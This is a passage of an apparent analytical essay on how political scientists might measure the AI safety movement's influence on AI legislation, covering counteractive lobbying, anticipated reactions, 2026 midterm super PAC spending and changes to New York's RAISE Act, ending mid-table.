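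Groups with more public support reported somewhat more influence, which is weak evidence that the support helped them. Telling policymakers about public preferences helped these groups no more than it helped unpopular ones, possibly because politicians already knew those preferences. This finding need not contradict Butler and Nickerson's study, in which legislators received new figures for their own districts, whereas Flöthe's category also includes moral arguments and claims about public support that any politician could have checked in a newspaper.

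If her results apply to American statehouses, the movement's polls may have mattered less than its knowledge of how to write an audit requirement. State senators in 2026 hardly needed advocates to tell them that voters distrust AI, but they may have needed someone to explain who is qualified to audit a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic could have explained that too, and they know more about their own models than any non-profit does.

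## Lobbying that cancels other lobbying

An AI safety group may help one legislator write an audit requirement while a trade association helps another remove it. If both are effective, the bill can end up where it started, and someone who looks only at the bill will think neither group had any influence. Opponents therefore tend to make the movement look less influential than it is, whereas allies tend to make it look more influential.

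Political scientists use the term "counteractive lobbying" for lobbying meant to cancel the effect of an opponent's lobbying. They first proposed the idea to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them.

### Why lobby a friend?

Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, proposed that groups lobby legislators who already agree with them to stop the other side from winning them over. In their model, a legislator has to choose between two options and isn't sure which is better for her. Two groups that want opposite outcomes can each pay to gather relevant information, such as what her voters think, and then decide whether to lobby her with it. The model assumes that lobbyists don't lie.

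Suppose a state senator thinks there is a 70% chance that voting for AI audits will help her get re-elected. (The numbers in this example are made up.) If nobody lobbies her, she votes yes. Advocates of audits already have the vote they want, so they have no reason to spend money on her.

The opponents do have a reason. Suppose they poll her district and get a bad result for the bill, one that is 3.5 times as likely if a yes vote would hurt her as if it would help her. Her odds that a yes vote would help were 7 to 3. Dividing by 3.5 makes them 2 to 3, a 40% chance, so she now plans to vote no.

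The advocates now have a reason to lobby her. If they bring evidence that is twice as likely if a yes vote would help her as if it would not, the odds that it would help her become 4 to 3, or 57%, and she votes yes. Because she also supported the advocates before either side lobbied her, an observer might conclude that they had wasted their money, but they would have lost her vote without spending it.

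The same hostile poll would bring a senator who began at 98% down only to 93%, so the opponents wouldn't lobby her and neither would the advocates. The model therefore predicts that groups concentrate on legislators who are close to undecided. It also predicts that if only one side lobbies a legislator, it will be the side she disagrees with, because the side she agrees with lobbies only in response.

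### The Bork nomination

Austen-Smith and Wright tested the model on the fight over Robert Bork, a conservative judge whom President Reagan nominated to the Supreme Court in 1987. Dozens of groups took sides, and the Senate rejected him by 58 votes to 42. The test required knowing how each senator was likely to vote before any lobbying, and which groups then lobbied that senator. Austen-Smith and Wright found evidence of counteractive lobbying, in which groups lobbied friendly senators in response to lobbying by the other side.

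It is hard to be sure that one side was responding to the other. Both sides might have read in the same newspaper that a senator was wavering and gone to see him the next morning. The records would then show that groups lobbied this friendly senator when their opponents did, even though neither side knew what the other was doing. To rule this out, a researcher would want the dates of the visits or a very good measure of how undecided each senator was.

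The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech challenged both the theory and the test in *The Multiple Ambiguities of "Counteractive Lobbying"* (1996). Austen-Smith and Wright defended both in the same journal, in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996). Baumgartner and Leech replied with a note, *Good Theories Deserve Good Data*, so the exchange did not end in agreement.

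Later research has found similar behaviour elsewhere. Solowiej and Collins (2009) looked at the briefs that outside groups filed in Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2001. Their paper, *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court*, reported strong support for the idea that groups file briefs to counter their opponents. *The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court* calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites surveys in which groups were more likely to lobby where their opponents were active, and a study in which companies became more politically active as unions did.

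### Lobbying as help

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) argues that the 1994 model gets the facts wrong. The model implies that the only allies groups lobby are weak ones, and that they lobby undecided legislators more than any ally. But most studies find that groups concentrate on their allies, avoid their enemies and seldom approach the undecided. For example, *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress* (Hojnacki and Kimball 1998) argues that groups give the highest priority to their allies on the committee handling a bill.

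In Hall and Deardorff's account, legislators lack time more than conviction. A senator may care about AI audits, but she also cares about crop prices and hospitals, and her office can't work on everything. A lobbyist who shares her goal gives her research, draft text and a count of likely votes, so she can do more to advance it.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours and spends 20 of them on audits. If a lobbyist saves her 10 hours by writing a speech she was going to give anyway, and she divides the saved time as she divides the rest, audits get only 2 more hours. A colleague who spends 60% of his time on audits would give them 6. Hall and Deardorff therefore expect groups to help their strongest allies most, the opposite of what Austen-Smith and Wright predict.

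Lobbyists can do better by making their help depend on how much work the senator's staff do. If a lobbyist matches each hour the staff spend on audits, their time there produces twice as much, and the senator may move some of it over from other issues. Suppose she cuts their work on everything else from 80 hours to 70, which brings their time on audits to 30 hours. With the lobbyist's 30, audits get 60 hours of work, even though the senator's opinion of audits hasn't changed.

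| | Counteractive lobbying | Lobbying as help |
|---|---|---|
| Whom groups lobby most | Undecided legislators | Their strongest allies |
| When they lobby an ally | When opponents might win her over | When she could use the help |
| Whether both sides lobby the same person | Often | Rarely |
| What lobbying changes | How she votes | How hard she works |

These accounts can both be right about different stages of a bill. Hall and Deardorff accept that groups will try to change a legislator's mind if the legislator's preference is weak, the matter will go to a public vote, and the result is in doubt. The Bork nomination probably met all three conditions for some senators. It is therefore a good place to look for counteractive lobbying, but we can't infer much from it about how often such lobbying happens while a committee is quietly rewriting a bill.

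Hall and Miler tested the idea that lobbying is a form of help to legislators by studying revisions to federal clean air rules during the 105th Congress (1997 and 1998). They used groups' own records and interviews with the main lobbyists, and found that the groups selectively helped sympathetic legislators, who then intervened more with the Environmental Protection Agency because of that help.

Voting records may therefore be a poor measure of the AI safety movement's influence. Scott Wiener would have voted for his own bills with or without the non-profits that sponsored them. If those groups made a difference, they probably did so by helping him produce a bill that could pass, or by finding out which of his colleagues were wavering. Hall and Deardorff point out that researchers who compare legislators' votes with the lobbying they received will underestimate the effect of this kind of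 help. They also argue that groups with no money for campaigns can provide it, since legislators want expertise as well as donations.

### How advocacy can look harmful

Advocates often work hardest on the bills that face the most opposition. This is a problem for researchers under both accounts, whether the two sides lobby the same senator or help different ones.

Suppose we score laws for strength, and that a bill with no lobbying on either side would end up at 50. Each unit of opposition takes away a point, and each unit of advocacy adds one:

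outcome = 50 − opposition + advocacy

The advocates have limited money and manage to match half of the opposition on each of three bills:

| Bill | Opposition | Advocacy | Outcome | Outcome without advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Advocates made bill C three times as strong as it would have been without them. But a researcher with only the advocacy and outcome columns will see that each extra unit of advocacy goes with a law one point weaker. She might conclude that advocates annoy legislators and tell a foundation to stop funding them.

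The size of her error depends on how much of the opposition the advocates match. If they match a fraction *k* of it, each unit of advocacy will appear to change the outcome by 1 − 1/*k* points. When *k* is one half, each unit appears to lower the outcome by one point. If they match the opposition fully, every bill ends at 50 and advocacy appears to have no effect. Even advocates who spend twice as much as their opponents would seem only half as effective as they are.

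Measuring the opposition too would not be enough to isolate the effect of advocacy on these three bills. If advocacy had no effect and each unit of opposition took away only half a point, the outcomes would still be 50, 40 and 30, as observed. Because advocacy is always half of opposition, the data can't separate their effects. The same problem arises when the movement and a developer back all the same bills.

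A fourth bill could settle the question. Suppose bill D faces opposition of 20, like bill B, but the advocates happen to receive a grant that month and spend 20 instead of 10. If D ends at 50, the advocates' extra effort added ten points. If it ends at 40, the sceptic was right. So the researcher needs bills on which the advocates lobbied much more or less than usual for reasons unrelated to the bill's prospects.

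She also needs to know where each bill stood before the lobbying began. If advocates raise one bill's score from 30 to 40 and ignore another that would score 50 without their help, their lobbying will seem to have done harm, even if nobody opposed either bill.

The net effect of advocacy also depends on which side moved first. In the example, advocates responded to opposition that would have been there anyway. But a campaign for audits may also frighten companies into lobbying against them. If each unit of advocacy provokes half a unit of opposition, it strengthens the law by only half a point overall. A researcher who held opposition constant would estimate the effect at one point. A funder who wants to know what her grant will do should use the half-point estimate, because it includes the opposition her grant would provoke.

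### The side that tries harder and loses

de Figueiredo and Cameron (2015), in *Informational Lobbying and Counter-Lobbying over Budgets*, show that the same thing can happen when everyone behaves sensibly. In their model, two groups want a legislature to fund rival projects. Nobody knows whether either project is any good, and the legislature slightly prefers the first group's project for partisan reasons. Each group decides how hard to search for proof that its own project is good, and keeps quiet if it finds the opposite.

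The favoured group wins unless only its rival finds proof, so it has little reason to search, and its search turns up the facts about 3% of the time. The rival can't win without proof, so it searches harder and turns up the facts about 25% of the time, but it still loses 88% of contests.

Without the rival's lobbying, the favoured project would win every time, so that lobbying accounts for all of the rival's 12% share of wins. The favoured group's lobbying improves its chances by only about a fifth of a percentage point if we hold the rival's effort fixed. Someone who saw only the results would wrongly conclude that the favoured group's lobbying was very effective and its rival's was useless.

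If voters elect a governor from the other party, the favoured group has to find proof to avoid a veto. It searches about eight times as hard, but its chance of winning falls from 88% to about 13%. A researcher who compared the two periods without accounting for the governor would conclude that lobbying greatly reduces a group's chance of winning.

de Figueiredo and Cameron compared the model's predictions with lobbying expenditure by 590 firms and unions in 12 states, and found the predicted patterns with few exceptions. That supports the model's account of who spends more. It doesn't measure how much any of the spending changed the budgets.

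Some AI safety groups have to lobby harder than others, especially when a governor or president opposes the bill. Others had both OpenAI and Anthropic on their side in Illinois. Comparing the movement's effort and success across these cases would mostly show how favourable the circumstances were.

### What lobbying disclosures leave out

A researcher might hope to find the missing data on opposition in the public reports that federal lobbyists have to file. Baumgartner and Leech collected about 19,000 of these reports for one filing period in 1996, the first year of a stricter disclosure law. The reports show who hired lobbyists, the total amount spent and the subjects the lobbyists worked on.

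Federal lobbying reports don't show which side a client was on. A company that lobbied on an AI bill may have wanted to pass it, kill it or change one definition. The reports also give a total for all of the client's lobbying, not an amount for each bill, so readers can't tell whether a technology company spent most of its money on AI safety or on taxes. Small spenders don't have to register, and the AI safety movement includes many small non-profits. The reports also don't cover campaigns that ask the public to write to Congress, or lobbying in state capitals such as Sacramento and Springfield, where state rules apply.

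Money is an imperfect measure of effort. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 70% chance that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for one. It gives only a 60% chance that the balance of lobbying between the two sides affects outcomes at all, and describes the evidence in this field as considerably worse than in other social sciences. If opposition does achieve more per dollar, two sides that spend the same amount won't cancel out.

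Researchers can fill some of the gaps by hand. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues in Washington for about four years. They recorded the groups active on each side, including on issues that made no progress. They found few neutral officials, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. In *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) then used the same issues to study how often business gets its way against different kinds of opponent.

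Nobody seems to have done this for AI bills. The easiest time to start would be before the next round of legislation, when researchers could ask each legislator's staff about the legislator's position and then record who visits. Studies of how one side's lobbying affects the other side's success are rare in any field, and Egerod and colleagues say "we know next to nothing" about the results of such competition.

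### The 2026 midterms

Election spending is easier to follow, because super PACs must report which candidates they support or oppose. The two AI networks, Public First Action and Leading the Future, are also an unusually clear case of one side mobilising against the other. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation.

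NDTV Profit reported these results in the week of the election:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own figures | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected by November 7, 2026 | 10 | 41 |
| Win rate | 59% | 85% |
| Spending per candidate | About $3.7 million | About $1.1 million |

The figures are provisional. Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still uncalled, so its final win rate could be from 85% to 90%. Both spending totals may also rise, since groups report their last weeks of spending after the election. The amounts per candidate are simple averages, and Public First's average is high partly because it spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who lost.

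Leading the Future clearly had the better record, but it supported plenty of candidates in safe seats. A made-up example shows how much difference that can make:

| | Candidates | Expected wins without the money | Expected wins with it | Wins added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, safe seats | 40 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 0 |
| Group X, close races | 8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Group Y, close races | 17 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

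Group X wins 42 of its 48 races, or 88%. Group Y wins about 10 of 17, or 60%, but its money added more than four times as many wins as Group X's did. The real networks may not resemble X and Y. Public First may have spent its money on candidates who were going to win anyway, including some who benefited from the general anger about AI. To find out, a researcher would need the candidates' poll numbers from before either network spent anything, and each side's spending in each race.

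Both networks ultimately want votes in Congress, but a winning candidate they supported may disagree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out for state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Another of its top beneficiaries, Ben McAdams of Utah, has called for federal guardrails.

Spending on a safe seat can still make sense if the aim is to gain access to the winner. Opponents of regulation only need to block a bill in one chamber or persuade the president to veto it. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few friendly senators might therefore be worth more to his side than the same number would be to Public First. Counting each side's wins misses this difference.

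Some of the most important effects may come from preventing opposing spending. Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million at the start of the campaign. Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the network's role in the Bores race. If safety advocates influenced those employees, they may have prevented more opposing spending than most of their own donors could have offset, though no group's win rate would reflect it.

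### Whose counter-lobbying is it?

Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million in 2026 by September, twice its original gift, according to The New Republic. That is nearly two thirds of what the network says it spent on the midterms, although the group doesn't have to spend all of the money on elections. The money on the other side came from OpenAI's president and from investors such as Marc Andreessen. We could therefore describe the contest either as the AI safety movement resisting the industry or as a dispute between one AI company and the president of another.

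The strength formula shows what is at stake in the choice. Suppose a bill faces opposition of 40. A company provides 15 units of advocacy and the movement's other donors provide 5, so the bill ends at 30. How much of that is the movement's influence depends on what the company would have done without it:

| If there had been no movement | Company's spending | Outcome | Movement's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
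| The company would have spent the same | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| The company would have spent nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| The company would have made up the difference | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The first row is plausible if Anthropic wanted to stop a rival's president from influencing who was elected to the next Congress and would otherwise have funded another group. The second is plausible if people in the movement persuaded Anthropic to give, or if it gave only because they had built an organisation worth funding. The third would mean that Anthropic had decided how much opposition it wanted to offset and didn't mind who paid to offset it.

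Similarly, if the movement's donors gave less because Anthropic was already giving $40 million, part of Anthropic's gift replaced their money instead of adding to it. They could have spent the savings on state lobbying, which would help the movement but not show up in a study of the midterms.

Anthropic's money may also have attracted opposition. Some donors who wouldn't pay to fight a few non-profits might pay to fight a competitor. If the company's 15 units brought in 10 more on the other side, the bill gained only 5 units of net support. Leading the Future existed before Anthropic's donations, so they can't be the reason it was created, but they could have increased what it raised later. The filings give the date and size of each donation, which would at least show whether Leading the Future's donors gave more after Anthropic did.

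## Influence through anticipated reactions

A state senator drafting an AI bill may leave out audits because she expects a super PAC to attack her for including them. If so, the super PAC has changed the bill without spending money or contacting her. Researchers who count donations, meetings and testimony will miss this influence. The AI safety movement can gain influence in the same way if a legislator keeps the audits because she expects campaigners to punish her for dropping them.

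In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich named this the rule of anticipated reactions. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, said privately that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. But his colleagues discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to their plans. They avoided policies that would have caused an outcry, so they seldom had to reverse one.

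Dür gives a similar example. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, probably considers how farm lobbies will respond before it suggests changing farm policy. If it proposes only what farmers will tolerate, they have little reason to lobby, and a powerful group will seem to be doing almost nothing.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe a broader version of this, which political scientists call the second face of power. The first face is winning a contested decision, and the second is keeping an issue from coming up for decision. They cite a small town where school administrators had serious grievances but knew that the town's leaders held different values and settled everything by unanimous vote. The administrators kept their grievances to themselves, so the grievances never came to a vote.

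### When the idea explains too much

It is easy to make claims about anticipated reactions that nobody could disprove. If the movement campaigns and wins, an analyst can credit the campaign. If it wins without campaigning, the analyst can say that legislators anticipated its reaction, and if it loses, that they would have passed something even worse without it. An analyst who accepts all three explanations will find the movement influential whatever happens, and could use the same reasoning to find an unrelated group, such as the dairy industry, influential too.

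*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, argues that their concept of nondecisions doesn't help empirical research because it lumps together issues that somebody covertly kept off the agenda and issues that a general bias in the system kept from coming up. The difference is important for AI policy. A legislature might never consider licensing frontier developers because companies scared its members, or because hardly anyone in the state had thought of it.

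Bachrach and Baratz had already answered the objection that a researcher can't observe something that didn't happen. She can still observe the grievance and whatever discouraged people from raising it. In the licensing case, she would need evidence that someone wanted licences, that a legislator considered them, and that the legislator dropped the idea because of a particular group's expected response. Without at least some of this evidence, she has no good reason to believe in the hidden influence.

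### A model of the threat

A simple model says that a legislator drops a provision if

probability of retaliation × damage from retaliation > value of the provision to her

Suppose the senator would accept a two-point fall in her chance of re-election to keep audits in her bill. An attack by the super PAC would lower her chance by ten points. (These numbers are made up.) Her decision then depends on how likely she thinks the attack is and on whether anybody would defend her:

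| What she believes | Probability of attack | Damage | Expected cost | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The super PAC has never attacked anyone over AI | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points | Keep audits |
| It has just attacked a legislator in another state | 30% | 10 points | 3 points | Drop audits |
| A rival network would defend her, halving the damage | 30% | 5 points | 1.5 points | Keep audits |

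Nobody spends money on the legislator's race in any of these rows, but the text of her bill changes twice. If she decides on the changes before introducing the bill, the public record will show only the final version.

Bachrach and Baratz list several conditions for a threat to work, and the model includes most of them. The senator has to know what would provoke the attack, believe that it would come, regard it as harmful and mind it more than losing the audits. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a congressman who thinks an attack by the president would help him get re-elected won't fear it.

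A super PAC doesn't have to spend money when its threat works, so most of its spending will follow threats that failed. For example, ten legislators might each have a bill that requires audits. Eight drop the requirement out of fear, and the super PAC spends $1 million against each of the two who refuse. A researcher who looked up the spending would find $2 million aimed at legislators who kept their audits. She might conclude that the money had no effect on policy, even though the threat of spending changed eight bills.

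*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) uses threats like these to explain why interest groups donate so little. The American sugar industry gained over $1 billion from federal protection in 1998, but its political committees gave only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. In one of the paper's examples, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to support the group. She then offers as much support as a $12,000 donation would buy without threats. The weaker candidate knows that the group could give her rival another $8,000, so she offers $8,000 worth of support as well, and the group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000.

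"The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions" models how interest groups can influence a candidate by threatening to donate to the opponent, and tests the model on US House elections from 1984 to 1990. As the model predicts, non-partisan groups rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and gave mainly to candidates who won easily. But a group that just wanted meetings with future members of Congress would probably also donate to likely winners. The data cover only the donations, because nobody recorded the threats.

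### Anthropic's restricted gifts

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit whose super PACs support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In April an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer had asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Several news organisations had assumed the money would help pay for election ads.

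According to Exame (2026), Anthropic later gave another $20 million, and a spokesperson for Public First Action said the group could use the company's money only to educate the public about AI policy. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Exame attributes $20 million of that to Anthropic, while Scripps News attributes half. Scripps probably compared both gifts with a total that included only the first. If so, other donors had given about $60 million, and Public First Action could threaten or defend candidates without Anthropic's money.

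The restricted money may also have helped with elections indirectly. A non-profit of this type can't make election work its main activity, which people usually take to mean that less than half of its spending can go to elections. So each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on education lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. The line between education and election work is also blurry. The group ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him. The ad may not count as political activity because it doesn't tell viewers how to vote.

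Anticipated reactions depend on what legislators believed. A senator who thought in March that Anthropic's millions would protect her had a reason to keep audits in her bill, even though that money could never have paid for ads urging people to vote for her. According to Transformer, the ambiguity probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future and making it politically safer to support stronger rules. That is plausible, but Transformer doesn't identify any politician who acted differently because of it.

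Good evidence would be a message from a legislator's office, sent between February and April, that mentioned the expected money as a reason to keep a provision. The evidence would be stronger if the office reconsidered the provision after learning about the restriction. A bill that stayed the same after April would be much weaker evidence, because many people may have missed the correction. In June the Los Angeles Times was still describing an "Anthropic-backed network" that spent millions on a House race.

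If such a message turned up, it would still be unclear who deserved the credit, because the senator would have been reacting to what she thought a company would do. Bachrach and Baratz mention people who conform to what they wrongly think somebody else wants, or who fear a punishment that would never have come. In such cases, the other party's reputation, rather than its real intentions, affected the outcome.

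### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. He lost to Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026, by 39% to 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the attack made little sense if the network only wanted to keep supporters of regulation out of that seat. The attack makes more sense as a warning to legislators elsewhere who might sponsor similar laws. The network might also have thought that Bores would be unusually effective in Congress, since he knows a lot about AI and had made it central to his campaign.

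Published totals for the AI money in this race range from $15 million to $27 million, mostly because reporters counted at different times and included different funds. The Los Angeles Times found over $7.5 million on each side shortly before the vote, which accounts for the lowest total. The later figures fit together reasonably well:

| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big, part of Leading the Future's network | Defeat Bores | Over $8 million |
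| Public First's network | Elect Bores | About $13 million |
| Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC, and perhaps smaller funds | Elect Bores | About $5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg's super PAC | Elect Lasher | $10 million |
| All outside groups, including others not listed | | Over $39 million |

Scripps News took the Think Big figure from Federal Election Commission records. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) used the same agency's records for the overall total and also reported Bloomberg's contribution. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the amount for Public First. City & State cites a Politico tally of around $18 million in support of Bores, which leaves roughly $5 million from Larsen's fund and any others in the tally. The two sides' totals add up to $26 million,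 close to the $27 million in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

The result doesn't show that the $8 million caused Bores's defeat. AI money supporting him exceeded the money against him by more than two to one, and Lasher had Bloomberg's money and endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman. Without the attack, Bores might have won, or he might have finished further behind because fewer people would have heard of him. Axios reports that he became nationally prominent as the network's top target, and WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that the spending against him prompted the Anthropic-linked groups to intervene.

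Legislators elsewhere could therefore draw opposite lessons. They now have more reason to think that sponsoring a safety law will provoke an attack, which raises the probability of one in the model. But the attack may do less damage than they feared. If it takes ten points from a candidate and the resulting fame and donations add back seven, the net loss is three. Even a 50% chance of an attack would then mean an expected loss of 1.5 points, and our senator would keep her audits.

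Bachrach and Baratz describe carrying out a threat as an admission of defeat, since the threat alone didn't work. They say it can make the next threat more believable, but can also weaken future threats if the victim finds the punishment bearable, like a child who loses a favourite toy for a while and decides that misbehaving was worth it. To find out which happened here, a researcher would have to look at the bills that other legislators drafted after June 23.

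### How the RAISE Act changed

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future existed, so fear of that network can't explain the June text. In December, after the network had formed, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with nearly the exact text of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

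New York governors can offer to sign a bill if legislators agree to pass a second one that amends it. Hochul and the legislature reached such a deal, and she signed the act on December 19 and the amendments the following March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describe the main changes:

| | Passed in June 2025 | SB 53, the basis for Hochul's draft | After the amendments |
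|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Cost or computing used to train a model | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety plan | Publish before releasing a model | Publish | Publish, but not necessarily before release |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

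The New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the resulting law went no further in substance than California's. That seems a little harsh, since the sponsors kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. City & State (2025) reports that Hochul treated her draft as a best offer, and that legislators refused it at first, then won back some provisions.

The sponsors' concessions are the clearest case here of an anticipated reaction. They expected Governor Hochul to veto the bill if they refused to amend it, so she could get most of what she wanted without vetoing anything. If, for example, they valued their own version at 10, hers at 6 and no bill at 0, refusing would be worthwhile only if they thought the chance of a veto was below 40%.

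It is harder to tell why Governor Hochul wanted SB 53's text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) says industry lobbyists negotiated the changes, arguing that state laws should match. If their argument persuaded her, this was ordinary lobbying. She might also have feared what AI companies and their donors would do, or preferred a lighter law from the start. Her demand for changes isn't strong evidence of fear, because she demands changes to about one in seven of the bills she receives (MultiState, 2025).

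The movement may have had the most influence by deterring Hochul from vetoing the bill. President Trump opposed state AI laws, and the industry wanted a weaker bill, but she signed one anyway. She may have expected a veto to provoke a backlash from safety campaigners, but she might equally have expected one from voters, most of whom wanted more regulation whether or not campaigners had contacted them. Bores said that he and his colleagues had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to destroy the bill, but he was then running for Congress on his record.

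### How to test for it

We know about the governor's draft because people who had seen it talked to reporters. A researcher can find provisions that were dropped earlier by comparing a sponsor's first drafts with the bill she introduced. If an audit requirement was in a January draft but not in the March bill, it was at least a real option. The researcher would still need an email or a note explaining the deletion, since lawyers also remove clauses that are badly written.

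She can also check whether drafts changed when events made a threat more or less credible, such as Leading the Future's launch in August 2025, Anthropic's first gift, the April report about its restrictions and the Bores result. Under the model, each event would affect mainly the legislators who were close to giving in. A senator who valued audits at nine points would have kept them throughout, and one who was about to retire would have had no re-election to lose. If retiring legislators dropped audits as often as everyone else, fear of attack ads probably wasn't the reason.

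Drafts won't reveal options that nobody wrote down, so the researcher should ask legislators' staff what they considered but never proposed. She should let them say whose reaction worried them before she mentions the movement. They may name OpenAI, the governor or the voters. A super PAC's threat also depends on voters, because attack ads hurt a candidate only if people believe them. One ad that Leading the Future aimed at Manhattan Democrats brought up Bores's past support from the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and asked whether he should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". None of the network's ads told these voters that AI safety laws were bad. The network apparently expected them to like AI safety and adjusted its message accordingly.

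The researcher should decide in advance what evidence would count against the claim. She should conclude that anticipated reactions to the movement had little effect on that bill if staff never discussed the movement, no early draft contained a weaker version, and nothing changed when the movement's threats lost credibility.

The movement also anticipates reactions. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept may see all of them pass without having any power over Congress. Similarly, if a non-profit drops liability from its proposal because it expects Anthropic to object, and then wins everything else, its perfect record partly reflects Anthropic's influence over the non-profit. A researcher would therefore also have to ask the non-profits which ideas they never took to a legislator.

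## Comparing outcomes where the allies disagree

A researcher can't easily separate the AI safety movement's influence from Anthropic's on bills they both wanted, so she might study only the provisions they disagreed on. One example is the outside audits in SB 53, which the bill's non-profit sponsors had supported but which were removed before Anthropic endorsed the bill. If Anthropic got what it wanted in most disputes like this one, she might naturally conclude that the company had the influence and the movement had mostly been lucky.

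Political scientists have used this design on the bigger question of whether American policy follows the affluent or everybody else. It helped produce one of the field's most famous results, but that result now looks doubtful, partly because of the design.

### Whose preferences become policy?

Martin Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a change in federal policy. For each question he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the change happened within four years. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page added the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and industries. They put average citizens (the 50th percentile), affluent citizens (the 90th) and the groups into a single regression.

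Support among average citizens, support among the affluent and backing from interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. When all three were considered together, average citizens hardly seemed to matter. If the other two groups were neutral, a policy change had about a 30% chance of happening whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% when support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, and from 16% to 47% when interest groups went from strong opposition to strong support.

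In Gilens and Page's account, average citizens often got the policies they wanted but had little influence over them. Bashir (2015) points out that their main claims are about causes, and that wealthy and average citizens have very similar preferences in their data.

That similarity also makes it hard for any regression to separate the influence of middle-income and affluent people, whose support had a correlation of 0.94 across the questions. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to get around this by keeping only questions on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. On the 723 questions where the poor and the affluent differed by that much, support among the affluent predicted policy and support among the poor didn't.

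Peter Enns objected in 2015 that two groups' support for a policy can differ by 10 points and their influence can still be hard to separate. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of affluent people want more school funding, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both issues, but both prefer school funding to the minimum wage. A government that tends to do whatever is more popular will favour schools whichever group it listens to. Enns called this coincidental representation.

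In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) replied that he had always distinguished a group's influence from the match between its preferences and policy. He also doubted that the match was close enough to leave middle-income Americans satisfied. The reply is fair, but influence is still hard to measure because a group's preferences can match policy by coincidence.

The same thing could easily happen with AI bills. Suppose the movement wants published safety plans and legal liability more than Anthropic does, but both care more about the plans than about liability. Legislators who ignored the movement would still pass the plans first, as the movement would have wanted. The most useful disputes are those in which the two rank the provisions differently.

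### Simpson's paradox

A more damaging criticism came in May 2026, when Enns argued in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that keeping only the questions with a gap had created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined.

A made-up AI example shows how. Take 80 disputed provisions. The company wants half of them more than the movement does, and the movement wants the other half more. They pass at these rates:

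| | Weak movement support | Strong movement support |
|---|---|---|
| Company wants it more | 15 of 30 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
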